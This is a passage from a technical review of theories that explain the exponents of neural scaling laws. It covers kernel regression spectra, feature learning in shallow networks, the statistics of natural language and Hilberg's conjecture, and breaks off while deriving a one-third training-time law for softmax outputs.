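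On real images, they estimated the dimension of the data and compared it with the exponents of two kinds of image classifier. They called the relationship "less clear". Two other experiments give the theory some support. Merging the 100 classes of an image data set into broader categories changed the error but not the exponent, as it should if the exponent depends on the surface of the inputs and not on the labels. Adding random noise to the pixels changed the exponent considerably, which also fits the theory because noise pushes the images off their surface in every direction. But the exponent also depends on the learner, since it rose with the width of the network up to a certain width, and features learned in training gave larger exponents than random ones.

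### What is the dimension of the data?

The theory makes a firm prediction only if someone can measure d independently. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the distances between neighbouring points in the last hidden layer of a trained network. In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 65% farther away than its nearest, but in 50 dimensions it is only about 2% farther, so small distortions in the distances can greatly change a high estimate. For language models, the uncertainty was so large that they could report only a lower bound on the dimension. Measuring the surface inside the network is also somewhat circular, since training has already shaped it.

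Inferring the dimension from the exponent is also unreliable. Sharma and Kaplan quote a model-size exponent of 0.076 for language, which would imply 53 dimensions. That exponent comes from a fit without a loss floor, and the 0.348 from the refit of DeepMind's runs would imply about 11. The estimate also depends on whether the data are assumed to be noisy. A data exponent of 0.37 gives 11 dimensions under the noise-free formula, 4/d, and 7 under the noisy one, 4/(4+d). The noise-free formula is hard to justify for text, which has a large irreducible error, because a network that fitted every training token exactly would be learning the noise.

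It is also unclear what the surface would be for text. An image can change gradually into another, but a sentence consists of discrete tokens, and replacing one can reverse its meaning. Sentences have no natural measure of distance over which the next word should vary smoothly. A network turns tokens into lists of numbers that could lie near a surface, but the network learns that surface, and the theory doesn't explain why the next word should depend smoothly on position along it.

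## Kernel regression: exponents from the spectrum of the data

The manifold theory requires the dimension of the data, which is hard to estimate for images and hard even to define for text. The theory of kernel regression instead uses a spectrum, a list of eigenvalues that can be estimated from a sample. Kernel regression also describes very wide neural networks whose weights hardly move during training.

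### A function made of fixed components

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity between any two inputs. Kernel regression predicts the output for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the n training inputs. The weights are those that best fit the training outputs, usually with a penalty on complicated functions.

A second description of the same method is more useful for learning curves. For a given kernel and distribution of inputs, every function the learner can produce is a sum of infinitely many fixed components, f(x) = Σₖ cₖφₖ(x). If the input is the time of day and the kernel depends only on how far apart two times are, the components are waves that complete zero, one, two or more cycles a day. The components are uncorrelated over the inputs and have an average square of 1, so the squared error of a prediction is the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients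 cₖ. Each component has an eigenvalue eₖ, which measures how strongly the kernel favours it, and k counts from the largest eigenvalue down. The learner minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + ω·Σₖ cₖ²/eₖ,

where ω is the strength of the penalty. A component with a small eigenvalue is expensive, so the learner uses it only if it greatly improves the fit.

Very wide networks behave like kernel regression because each of their many weights needs to move only a little to fit the data. The output's sensitivity to each weight therefore barely changes during training, and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler defined the corresponding kernel, the neural tangent kernel. It multiplies the output's sensitivity to each weight at one input by its sensitivity to the same weight at the other input, then sums over all weights. In the limit of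 infinite width, training by gradient descent until the training loss is zero gives the same predictions as regression with this kernel and no penalty.

### The rate without noise

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived an approximate formula for the average learning curve of any kernel. In their theory the learner recovers a share eₖ/(eₖ + u) of component k. The threshold u falls as the sample grows, and it solves

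n = ω/u + Σₖ eₖ/(eₖ + u).

Without a penalty the first term vanishes, so the learned shares add up to exactly n. Kernel regression therefore learns about n components from n examples, those with the largest eigenvalues.

Now suppose that the eigenvalues fall as k^(−b) and the target's power cₖ² falls as k^(−a), with a and b both above 1. The learner recovers the components up to a rank K proportional to n. The components beyond K hold a total power of about K^(−(a−1))/(a−1), which contributes an error of order n^(−(a−1)). The learned components are also slightly incomplete. The first one falls short by a share of about u, or K^(−b), and squaring this gives an error of order n^(−2b). The slower of the two terms dominates, so

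β = min(a − 1, 2b).

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, derived this scaling independently. The exponent is usually a − 1, but it cannot exceed 2b, a limit it reaches when the target has much less power in the late components than the kernel allows for.

A penalty of fixed strength lowers the exponent to min(a − 1, 2b)/b. The term ω/u then accounts for most of the sample size n, so the threshold falls only as 1/n and the learner reaches rank n^(1/b) instead of n.

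If many components share an eigenvalue, the learning curve falls in steps instead of at a steady slope. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Bordelon and colleagues show that the components are polynomials, with about d^ℓ/ℓ! of them at degree ℓ. The error from the degree-ℓ components falls little until n reaches that number. In an experiment with 20-dimensional normal inputs and a weak penalty, the error dropped sharply near 20 and 210 examples, which are the numbers of components of degree 1 and 2.

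### The rate with noise

If the outputs contain noise of variance σ², each learned component adds about σ²/n to the error, like any other estimated parameter. Learning K components therefore gives an excess error of about

σ²K/n + K^(−(a−1)).

The two terms are equal when K is of order n^(1/a), which gives

β = (a − 1)/a.

To achieve this rate, the learner must adjust the penalty to the sample size so that K grows as n^(1/a). Andrea Caponnetto and Ernesto De Vito proved in 2007 that this is the best possible rate in the worst case. The formula matches Hutter's α/(1+α) for Zipf-distributed items, with α = a − 1. The two agree because a component is worth learning once its power k^(−a) exceeds about σ²/n, much as Hutter's learner has probably seen an item once its probability exceeds 1/n.

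The rates for smooth functions are a special case. With d inputs, the number of waves with up to f cycles grows as f^d, so the k-th wave has about k^(1/d) cycles. For a function of smoothness s, the power in waves with more than f cycles falls as f^(−2s). The power beyond the k-th wave therefore falls as k^(−2s/d), so a = 1 + 2s/d. The noisy rate (a − 1)/a becomes 2s/(2s + d), which is Stone's exponent, and the noise-free rate a − 1 becomes 2s/d. Kernel regression achieves these rates if the kernel's eigenvalues fall fast enough.

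### From one exponent to the other

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, and also Bordelon's group, found larger exponents than the classical ones, and Spigler's group attributed this to the difference between typical and worst cases. In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021), Cui, Loureiro and colleagues showed that the difference came from noise. The classical results assumed noisy data and a well-chosen penalty, while the newer ones assumed no noise. Under the same assumptions, the typical and worst-case rates agree.

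They also found that a single learning curve can show both exponents. With a = 2, b = 2 and a noise variance of 0.01, the best number of components would be √(n/0.01), or 10√n, but n examples can determine at most n components. Below n = 100, the learner therefore does best by fitting n components, as if there were no noise. Above n = 100, it does best with only 10√n. Leaving out constants, the error is as follows.

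| Examples n | Best number of components | Error without noise | Excess error with noise, best penalty | Excess error with noise, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

With the best penalty, the exponent changes from 1 to 1/2 near 100 examples. Without a penalty, the excess error stops falling at a level proportional to the noise variance, because the number of fitted components grows as fast as the number of examples. A well-chosen penalty removes this plateau.

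For a up to 2, the crossover comes at a sample size of about σ^(−2/(a−1)). With the same noise variance of 0.01, that is 10,000 examples for a = 1.5 and 10 billion for a = 1.2. A noise-free exponent measured on small samples can therefore overstate how fast the error falls on large ones. The overstatement is serious only if a is well above 1, since for a = 1.2 the noise-free exponent is 0.2 and the noisy one is 0.17.

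Cui and colleagues derived these rates by applying formulas to infinitely many components, although the formulas had been proved for a number of components that grows in proportion to the sample size. Their simulations agreed with the rates, and others later proved them under weaker assumptions.

### Predicting exponents for real data

Cui and colleagues also estimated a and b for real data from the spectrum of the kernel and the target, and only then compared the predicted exponents with measured learning curves. They used pictures of handwritten digits (odd or even), pictures of clothes (T-shirt or coat) and a table of 81 attributes of superconducting materials, whose critical temperature the learner had to predict. They also added artificial noise to the outputs. Converted to a and b, their estimates are:

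| Data | Kernel | b | a | Exponent without noise | Exponent with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Polynomial | 1.3 | 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Digits | Polynomial | 1.2 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Digits | Gaussian | 1.65 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Superconductors | Gaussian | 2.7 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The measured curves agreed well with the predicted slopes. Without a penalty, the curves for clothes bent from the noise-free slope to a plateau, as predicted. With the best penalty, the test was weaker because the noise-free and noisy exponents are so close. The curves for digits appeared to reach the noisy exponent, those for clothes showed only the noise-free one, and those for superconductors did not distinguish the two. The estimates also depend somewhat on how the power law is fitted, since the spectrum follows it only roughly.

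These exponents are in the same range as many that researchers have measured in deep networks, although the learner here is a fixed kernel. Small exponents are therefore not specific to deep learning. They arise whenever much of the target's power lies in components to which the kernel gives little weight.

Bordelon's group tested whether neural networks follow the kernel's theoretical curves. On artificial data, two-layer networks with 10,000 hidden units and four-layer networks with 500 units per hidden layer did. So did a network trained on up to 8,000 images of digits. For the digits, however, the group calculated the theoretical curve from the components and labels of all 8,000 images, including the test images, so it explained the results but was not a forecast.

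The exponents are smaller in classification. Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions*, studied noise-free labels equal to the sign of a target function. If a − 1 is at most b, the error rate of a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, falls with exponent (a − 1)/(a + 1). Ridge classification, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by penalised squared error, has exponent (a − 1)/(2a) even with the best penalty. For a = 2 these exponents are 1/3 and 1/4.

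The ridge exponent is exactly half of the noisy regression exponent, although the labels contain no noise. A ridge classifier fits +1 and −1 as if they were values of the target function, and the part of the sign that it cannot fit acts as noise. The factor of one half arises because the error rate is proportional to the angle between the learned and true functions, while the squared error is proportional to the square of that angle. The support vector machine's error fell faster than the ridge classifier's in every case, and faster than the classical worst-case guarantees. For example, with b = 2 and a large a, the guaranteed exponent is 0.4 and the support vector machine's is 0.5.

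### Networks that reweight their components

The kernel account fails when training changes the components. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that the kernels of ordinary networks kept changing substantially throughout training, and that their error fell with computing power at quite different exponents than in a model with fixed components. This doesn't imply that the data exponent must change too.

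In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) studied a network that can strengthen or weaken its initial components during one-pass training. If the components stay fixed, gradient descent learns component k after about 1/eₖ steps. After n steps it has learned about the first n^(1/b) components, as with a fixed penalty, so the error falls with exponent (a − 1)/b.

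If the components can change, the outcome depends on how a − 1 compares with b. For a target with a − 1 < b, which the kernel can represent only with an infinite penalty, the kernel keeps growing during training, in proportion to n^(1−β). Training then has the effect of n·n^(1−β) = n^(2−β) steps with a fixed kernel. The exponent must therefore satisfy β = (2 − β)(a − 1)/b, which gives

β = 2(a − 1)/(a − 1 + b).

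With a = 1.5 and b = 2 the exponent rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and for very hard targets it nearly doubles. If a − 1 is greater than b, the error is lower but the exponent stays the same. All four real examples from Cui and colleagues have hard targets, with a − 1 less than b.

The comparison is with a fixed-component network trained in the same way, not with the best kernel method. Kernel regression without a penalty would achieve an exponent of 0.5 on the same noise-free problem, better than 0.4. When a + b is below 3, the formula gives an exponent above a − 1, which would mean learning more components than there are examples. This can happen because the derivation first assumes very large batches, so the formula cannot give the data exponent in that range when batches are small.

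Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on four-layer networks that learned functions on a circle. When they changed the target's power spectrum and the network's activation function (the nonlinear step each unit applies), the measured exponents followed the predictions closely. The formula also worked for a million generated images of digits. On CIFAR-5M, a large set of small colour images, a convolutional network's loss fell at the predicted rate at first and then faster, possibly because the theoretical model only recombines its initial components, while a real network can build new ones. The model also uses squared error and plain gradient descent, unlike most modern networks.

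### Networks that find new directions

A fixed kernel that treats every direction equally uses data inefficiently when only a few directions matter. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of d inputs with equal variance, and the i-th largest weight is proportional to i^(−γ), but the learner doesn't know which inputs have the largest weights. With n < d samples, least squares then recovers only a fraction n/d of the target, as in Nakkiran's example.

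Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, analysed a network that solves this problem by giving each input two weights and multiplying them. Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, then acts as a penalty on the absolute size of each product, which sets the unimportant ones to zero. For γ above 1/2 and noisy outputs, the excess error falls, apart from logarithmic factors, with exponent

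β = 1 − 1/(2γ).

This exponent matches the noisy kernel formula (a − 1)/a with a = 2γ, but here the learner finds the order of the components from the data. When n is much larger than d^(2γ), estimating every weight reduces the error, and the total error falls as d/n.

The same exponents hold for networks that square their hidden inputs, with n/d in place of n. Each component is a direction in the input space, which takes about d numbers to describe. Learning K directions adds an error of order Kd/n, and leaving out the rest adds one of order K^(1−2γ). The direction of rank k is therefore worth learning once n exceeds about k^(2γ)·d. For d = 1,000 and γ = 1, the first direction can be learned after about 1,000 examples and the tenth after about 100,000, ignoring constants. A kernel that treats all directions equally would need about d²/2, or 500,000, examples to learn much of the quadratic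 part.

*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) proves the exponent 1 − 1/(2γ) for a broader family of targets, in which each direction contributes through its own nonlinear function. It also proves that a two-layer network reaches this exponent when training first finds the directions, using a method that resembles the early steps of gradient descent, and then fits the output weights. Once the sample is large enough to reveal all m directions, the exponent becomes 1. If γ is below 1/2, the error hardly falls until n reaches about md, because no small group of directions accounts for most of the target.

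The network learns each direction abruptly, but the error summed over many directions falls smoothly. In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) found the same for one-pass training. The theory is close to the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, with directions in place of skills, but the abrupt learning is derived from the mathematics of the network rather than assumed.

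The better exponent depends on the weight decay and on the shape of the nonlinear functions. Defilippis, Xu and colleagues found that with too little weight decay the network begins to fit the noise, and its error peaks when the sample size (n, or n/d for the squaring network) is near d. If the nonlinear functions have no quadratic part, the best algorithms of a standard type need more data, and for most such functions the exponent halves. The 2026 proofs assume evenly spread normal inputs and a number of directions that stays fixed as d grows.

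*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) considers targets whose number of directions is proportional to d. The derivation isn't rigorous, but it gives the same exponents, and Nguyen and Barbier compared it with networks trained by Adam, a common optimiser. The target had 100 directions in 200 dimensions, with γ = 1. A network with as many hidden units as the target had directions did worse on limited data than a smaller one, because its extra units fitted noise. When the width matched the number of learnable directions, the error fell with the predicted exponent of 1/2, and the exponent then approached 1. It stayed slightly below 1 because the weakest 5% or so of the directions remained unlearned. Nguyen and Barbier could not tell whether the algorithm or their training settings caused this.

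With a second hidden layer, the hierarchy no longer affects the exponent. In their calculation, the network learns nothing until n is of order d times the width of the first layer, and the error then falls as 1/n whatever the strengths of the later features. A power-law hierarchy of features therefore doesn't guarantee a small exponent, because the exponent also depends on where the hierarchy is in the network.

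A designer who knows that outputs depend on small groups of neighbouring inputs can also get past the limits of a general kernel by building this structure into the kernel, without learning new components. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), if both the target and the kernel are sums over patches, and the kernel's patches of s inputs are at least as large as the target's, the exponent is proportional to 1/s instead of 1/d, where d is the input dimension. A 3 by 3 pixel patch of a 32 by 32 colour image contains 27 of the image's 3,072 numbers, so the exponent is more than a hundred times larger.

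For some targets, the gap between fixed kernels and networks is far larger than a change of exponent. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) considers a sawtooth function that a network of depth L can compute with few units. Regression with the neural tangent kernel needs on the order of 4^L examples, about a million for L = 10, whereas the best possible method for networks of that size needs a number that grows only as a power of L. The gap appears when a function oscillates much faster than expected for the size of its network, and experiments on smooth targets found no such gap. The lower number is a statistical limit, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the network that achieves it.

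## Language models: exponents from the statistics of text

Cui and colleagues first measured a spectrum, then used it to predict the exponents of kernel regression on images. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) attempt something similar for language models in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They measure how much easier the next token is to predict given more of the preceding text, and how quickly the association between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows. Together, these two measurements give a data exponent.

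### Usable context

Let H(t) be the average log loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities and sees the previous t tokens. More context never makes this predictor worse, so H(t) cannot rise with t. The theory assumes that it falls towards a floor as a power law:

H(t) − H∞ ∝ t^(−h).

The floor H∞ is the entropy rate, the log loss that remains even with unlimited context.

The second measurement compares how often each pair of tokens occurs t positions apart with how often it would if the tokens were independent. The differences form a matrix with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the matrix, gives the strength of association at distance t. The theory assumes that this strength falls as t^(−c).

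A learner has to estimate the table from its n training tokens, so each entry has a sampling error of order n^(−1/2), just like the estimated bias of a coin. The association at distance t stands out from this noise only if t^(−c) is larger than n^(−1/2), which means that n must exceed about t^(2c). Therefore n tokens reveal associations up to a distance of about

t* ∝ n^(1/(2c)).

Now suppose that a network cannot use tokens further back than t*, but makes nearly ideal use of those within that distance. Its loss is then about H(t*), and its excess loss is proportional to (t*)^(−h). Substituting t* gives

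excess loss ∝ n^(−h/(2c)), so β = h/(2c).

In this theory, more data lowers the loss by lengthening the usable context. The exponent is small if extra context helps little or associations fade quickly.

*Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) introduced the idea of a usable context that grows with the sample. Cagnetta and Wyart derived it for artificial grammars and tested it on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, but did not yet connect the exponent to measurable properties of real text.

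The assumption that the network makes nearly ideal use of visible tokens needs its own calculation. The token at distance t can lower the loss by H(t−1) − H(t), which is of order t^(−h−1). Suppose that, once n has passed the threshold t^(2c), the part of this gain that the network still misses shrinks as (t^(2c)/n)^δ. Adding up the missed gains over all visible distances gives a total of order n^(−h/(2c)) if δ is larger than h/(2c), because the most distant tokens then dominate. If δ is smaller, the nearest tokens dominate and the total falls only as n^(−δ). The general result is therefore

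β = min(δ, h/(2c)).

The exponent depends on the text alone only if δ is the larger of the two. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for kernel methods, shallow networks and n-gram models (which predict from counts of short strings). These methods perform poorly when there are many possible contexts, and the number of contexts grows exponentially with their length.

### Measuring the two exponents

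The study used two collections of text, TinyStories and WikiText. TinyStories contains short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText contains Wikipedia articles. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens in both cases.

Estimating the correlation exponent c requires only counting pairs of tokens. For TinyStories, the strength of association between tokens followed a power law over distances from 1 to 200 tokens, and most stories are no longer than that. For WikiText, it did not follow a single power law, so the fit used only six distances between 1 and 32, the range that the trained networks could use. Both texts had a small peak at a distance of about 10 tokens, which the fits did not account for.

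The entropy exponent h is harder to measure because most long contexts never occur twice. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated it from the losses of trained networks. The average loss of a network that sees t tokens is never below H(t), and it should approach H(t) as the training set grows. For short contexts, the losses settled as n increased. The fit for TinyStories used contexts of 1 to 16 tokens. For WikiText, only the first three points had clearly settled, and the estimate of h uses those.

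To check whether h depended on the kind of network, they repeated the measurement with other transformers, with Mamba (a different type of network), and with infini-gram, a program that looks up strings in the training text. The curves agreed, which makes it more plausible that h describes the text, at least for short contexts.

### Comparison with trained networks

To measure β directly, Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 98 million parameters (up to 600 million for WikiText) and checked at each sample size whether a larger network did better. They also tuned the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and number of passes over the data, usually 8 to 20. The sample size n counts distinct tokens, so the curves describe the data-limited regime. For each n, they took the lowest loss across several maximum context lengths. They then fitted a power law to the losses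 for the smallest training sets and repeated the fit as they added larger ones.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent h | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent c | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted β = h/(2c) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured β, 5 smallest training sets | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Measured β, 8 smallest | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
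| Measured β, 12 smallest | 0.149–0.175 | – |

The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals. With 100 times more data, the usable context on TinyStories should grow by a factor of 100^(1/1.76), or about 14, and the excess loss should fall to 100^(−0.185), or 43%, of its original value. On WikiText, the context should grow by a factor of about 12 and the excess loss should fall to 52% of its original value. Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times more data on TinyStories and about 140 times more on WikiText.

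A second test uses the separate learning curve for each context length t. If the usable context limits the loss, multiplying each loss by t^h and dividing each sample size by t^(2c) should make these curves coincide. They did so for both texts, and the match became visibly worse when c was outside its measured range, or when h was outside 0.31 to 0.34 for TinyStories and 0.23 to 0.30 for WikiText. This is a harder test than the slope of a single line because many curves must agree at once.

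LLaMA-style networks trained on TinyStories were an exception. Their curves collapsed best with c between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the 0.88 from counting pairs. With those values the formula would give β between 0.23 and 0.27, but the networks' overall loss was compatible with β = 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

### What the agreement depends on

Cagnetta and colleagues fitted power laws to the total loss, against both context length and sample size, without subtracting the floor. Their collapse also rescales the total loss. As with the Baidu measurements, leaving the floor in makes the fitted exponents too small, but the prediction can still match because the predicted and measured exponents shrink by the same factor. If the loss after n tokens is H(t*), its log-log slope against n is the log-log slope of H against t divided by 2c, whatever the floor.

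The agreement is therefore evidence for the link between data and context, but 0.185 and 0.141 are exponents of the excess loss only if the floor is close to zero. Otherwise, the 43% in the example is not a share of the excess either. The two exponents can't be compared directly with the values between 0.28 and 0.6 found for large language models in fits that include a floor, or with the value of one third derived from the training process in a rival theory.

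The value of h is less independent of the result than c, because it comes from the losses of networks like those whose learning curve it predicts, while c comes from the text alone. Since c is almost the same for both texts, the difference between the two predictions comes mainly from h. The theory's most distinctive claim, that learning is slower where associations fade faster, is therefore almost untested on real text. A collection of text with a very different c would provide a much stronger test.

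To check the assumption that learning within the usable context is fast, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted δ for contexts of up to 12 tokens, using one network on TinyStories. Every value was larger than 0.185. But these fits included a floor, which raises the fitted exponent, and the fit that gave 0.185 did not. This biases the comparison in favour of the assumption, and the comparison covers only the shortest contexts.

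The measured exponent on TinyStories drifts down as the fit includes larger training sets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a departure when the usable context approaches the network's maximum context, but a floor would cause the same drift. Even their largest training sets gave a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, and they say the most pressing question is whether the theory holds for trillions of tokens and contexts above 100,000. By their formula, with c = 0.88, increasing the usable context from 30 tokens to 100,000 would take about 1.6 million times as much text.

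### Contexts of thousands of characters

Measurements on much longer contexts give some support to the mechanism but not to fixed exponents. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, computed the log loss of four language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as a function of context length. On web text the loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, and beyond 1,000 characters it was almost identical for three of the four models. It fell much more slowly than the curve at short contexts would suggest, so a value of h fitted to the first 16 tokens probably overstates how much a network gains from longer contexts. On poetry the loss seemed to level off.

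Scheibner and colleagues also followed a 1.7-billion-parameter model through training. Its loss at short contexts quickly came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. The usable-context theory predicts this order. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of more training steps.

The measured correlations are harder to reconcile with the formula. In web text, the mutual information between two characters, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other, fell with distance only as d^(−0.12) over at least a hundredfold range of distances. When an association is weak, mutual information is proportional to the square of its strength, so the strength would fall as d^(−0.06). If the same held for tokens, c would be 0.06 at these distances, and a context 1,000 times longer would need only about 2.3 times more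 data. Sampling noise would then hardly limit the usable context, and β would depend on δ instead. The comparison is rough because these are characters rather than tokens, and some of the long-range association may reflect differences in subject and style between documents. On Wikipedia, the association was weaker and seemed to drop more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

Long contexts may help because they let the reader learn the grammar that produced the text, a reason that has little to do with pairs of tokens. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) treats this grammar as unknown to the reader. In that model, the loss falls slowly at long contexts mainly because each token removes a little of the remaining uncertainty about the grammar. On this account, the curve of H(t) is itself a learning curve.

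### Hilberg's conjecture

The assumption that H(t) falls as a power law is older than neural language models. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English text by asking people to guess each next character from the ones before it. He thought the entropy per character levelled off after about 100 characters. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011), the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's dozen or so points on logarithmic axes in 1990 and saw roughly a straight line. Hilberg conjectured that the total entropy of a text of t characters grows only as √t, so a text 100 times longer would contain only 10 times as much information. The entropy per character would then fall as 1/√t, and a reader with unlimited preceding text could predict the next character with certainty.

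Shannon's data stop at about 100 characters, so this was a bold extrapolation. A weaker version keeps the power law but allows a positive entropy rate:

total entropy of t characters ≈ H∞·t + A·t^b, with b between 0 and 1.

The second term is what Bialek and colleagues call predictive information, and its slope is the excess loss on the next character, so h = 1 − b. Hilberg's original value of b = 1/2 gives h = 1/2, and the h of 0.325 measured on TinyStories gives b = 0.675. Dębowski notes that a source with finitely many hidden states cannot produce a term that grows like this, because the information that one stretch of its text carries about the next is at most the logarithm of the number of states. He attributes the power law to texts referring repeatedly to an endless supply of independent facts, which is close to Hutter's idea of unbounded complexity.

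Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski (2016), in *Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language*, tested the conjecture by compressing 20 collections of text in six languages, some as large as 7.8 gigabytes. Their compressor predicts each character from those before it and updates its statistics as it reads, so the compressed size is its total log loss, and the size per character is its average loss per character so far. Fitting Hilberg's formula plus a constant gave an average b of 0.77. Averaging doesn't change an exponent below 1, so the compressor's excess loss falls with a data exponent of about 0.23.

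A different formula, in which the logarithm of the size per character approaches its limit as a power of n, fitted better and gave b ≈ 0.88. Both exponents varied little between languages. The estimated entropy rate of English was 1.30 bits per character with the first formula and 1.13 with the second, so the estimated floor again depended on the choice of formula. Takahira and colleagues concluded that the entropy rate is almost certainly above zero.

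Newer evidence reopens the question. Scheibner and colleagues argue that, for some kinds of text, the entropy left after a model has identified the kind of text must be below half a bit per character, less than half the estimate from compression. Their curves for web text showed no plateau. This is consistent with Hilberg's original conjecture but doesn't establish it, because a loss that is still falling at 10,000 characters could level off at 100,000.

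### From word frequencies to a limit on the exponent

In *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, Dębowski (2025) connects Hilberg's conjecture to word frequencies. He argues that if words follow a Zipf distribution, the vocabulary grows by Heaps' law. If each new word also adds some information that the earlier text did not contain, the total information beyond H∞·t grows at least as fast as the vocabulary. This growth limits how fast any language model can improve.

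The Santa Fe process, an artificial text that Dębowski studied years before Hutter's paper, illustrates these steps. Each token consists of a number k, drawn from a Zipf distribution with tail exponent α, and a bit that is always the same for that k. If a fair coin flip sets the bit for each k, this is Hutter's model with random binary labels. Then b = 1/(1+α), and an ideal predictor's excess loss falls with exponent 1 − b = α/(1+α), which is Hutter's exponent.

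For other kinds of text, the argument gives only a ceiling:

β ≤ 1 − b.

Apart from a limited amount of randomness in training, a network's information about new text comes only from its training text. It therefore cannot predict better than an ideal predictor that uses all of that text, and this predictor's excess loss falls as n^(−(1−b)). The proof covers any kind of network but applies to the loss on the worst-placed stretch of later text. A network that learns badly can have a much smaller exponent.

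The first two steps are the weakest for real language. With α close to 0, as in real word frequencies, vocabulary should grow almost in proportion to the text, but in novel-length texts it grows as about the 0.8 power of their length. Words also come in bursts, and for text with such long-range dependence the proof may give only a looser upper bound. The second step requires that no fact can be worked out from the others. Dębowski presents the Santa Fe process as a mathematical abstraction, not a literal model of how people write.

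With b ≈ 0.8, a typical estimate from compression, the ceiling would be 0.2. Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of about 0.095 is below this ceiling, but the 0.366 from the refit of DeepMind's runs is well above it. The true b may be smaller than 0.8, and the true ceiling higher, because the compressor learns more slowly than an ideal predictor, so its total excess loss can grow faster than the predictive information of the text. An exponent of 0.366 requires b to be at most 0.634.

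The ceiling also limits where h/(2c) can apply. If the same power law holds from short contexts up to the size of the whole training set, the ceiling equals h, so the formula exceeds it whenever c is below 1/2. The c values of 0.88 and 0.94 are well above 1/2, but distant characters in web text suggest a value of 0.06, and something other than sampling noise would have to limit learning there.

The frequencies of rare words set the upper bound in Dębowski's argument, but the formula of Cagnetta and colleagues contains no word frequencies. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart found that giving artificial grammars Zipf-distributed rules did not change the exponent of next-token prediction. However, the compression experiments suggest that growing context can't fully explain slow learning. The compressor's loss fell slowly over gigabytes of text even though it used at most 32 characters of context, and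 shuffling the sentences of a newspaper collection barely changed its curve.

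## Training time: power laws without power laws in the data

Theories usually attribute small data exponents to some property of the data: a heavy tail of rare items, a high-dimensional surface, a slowly falling spectrum, or associations in text that fade with distance. Several papers from 2026 argue that the exponent of language models comes from training instead. On this view, the loss falls slowly because gradient descent takes a long time to make a network confident, and it would fall just as slowly on data without a power law.

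### Softmax and confident predictions

The last layer of a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, which can be any number. A function called softmax turns the scores yᵢ into probabilities:

qᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two tokens, if one scores 2 higher than the other, it gets a probability of 88%. A lead of 5 gives 99.3%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. No finite lead gives 100%, so a network needs very large scores to be almost certain.

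Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, 2026) isolated this step in a network with one layer of weights followed by softmax. A fixed teacher network of the same form turned 32 random numbers into probabilities for 128 outcomes, and a student network learned to reproduce them under log loss. The spread of the teacher's scores, κ*, determines how peaked the target probabilities are. When κ* was small, the student's excess loss fell roughly exponentially with the number of training steps. When κ* was large, it fell as a power law with exponent 1/3, although the inputs contained no power law.

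### Deriving the one-third law

The student's weights started at zero and soon became nearly proportional to the teacher's, so training then mostly had to make them larger. Suppose the student's scores are the teacher's scores with the scale reduced from κ* to κ. For each input, let Δ be the gap between the two highest scores at scale 1. If κ* is very large, the teacher gives the top outcome a probability of nearly 1. The student's top score leads by only κΔ, so the student's loss on this input is about ln(1 + e^(−κΔ)).

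This loss is tiny unless Δ is around 1/κ or less. The average loss therefore depends on how often the two best outcomes nearly tie. If the gap has a probability density ρ at zero, about ρ/κ of the inputs have a gap below 1/κ, and

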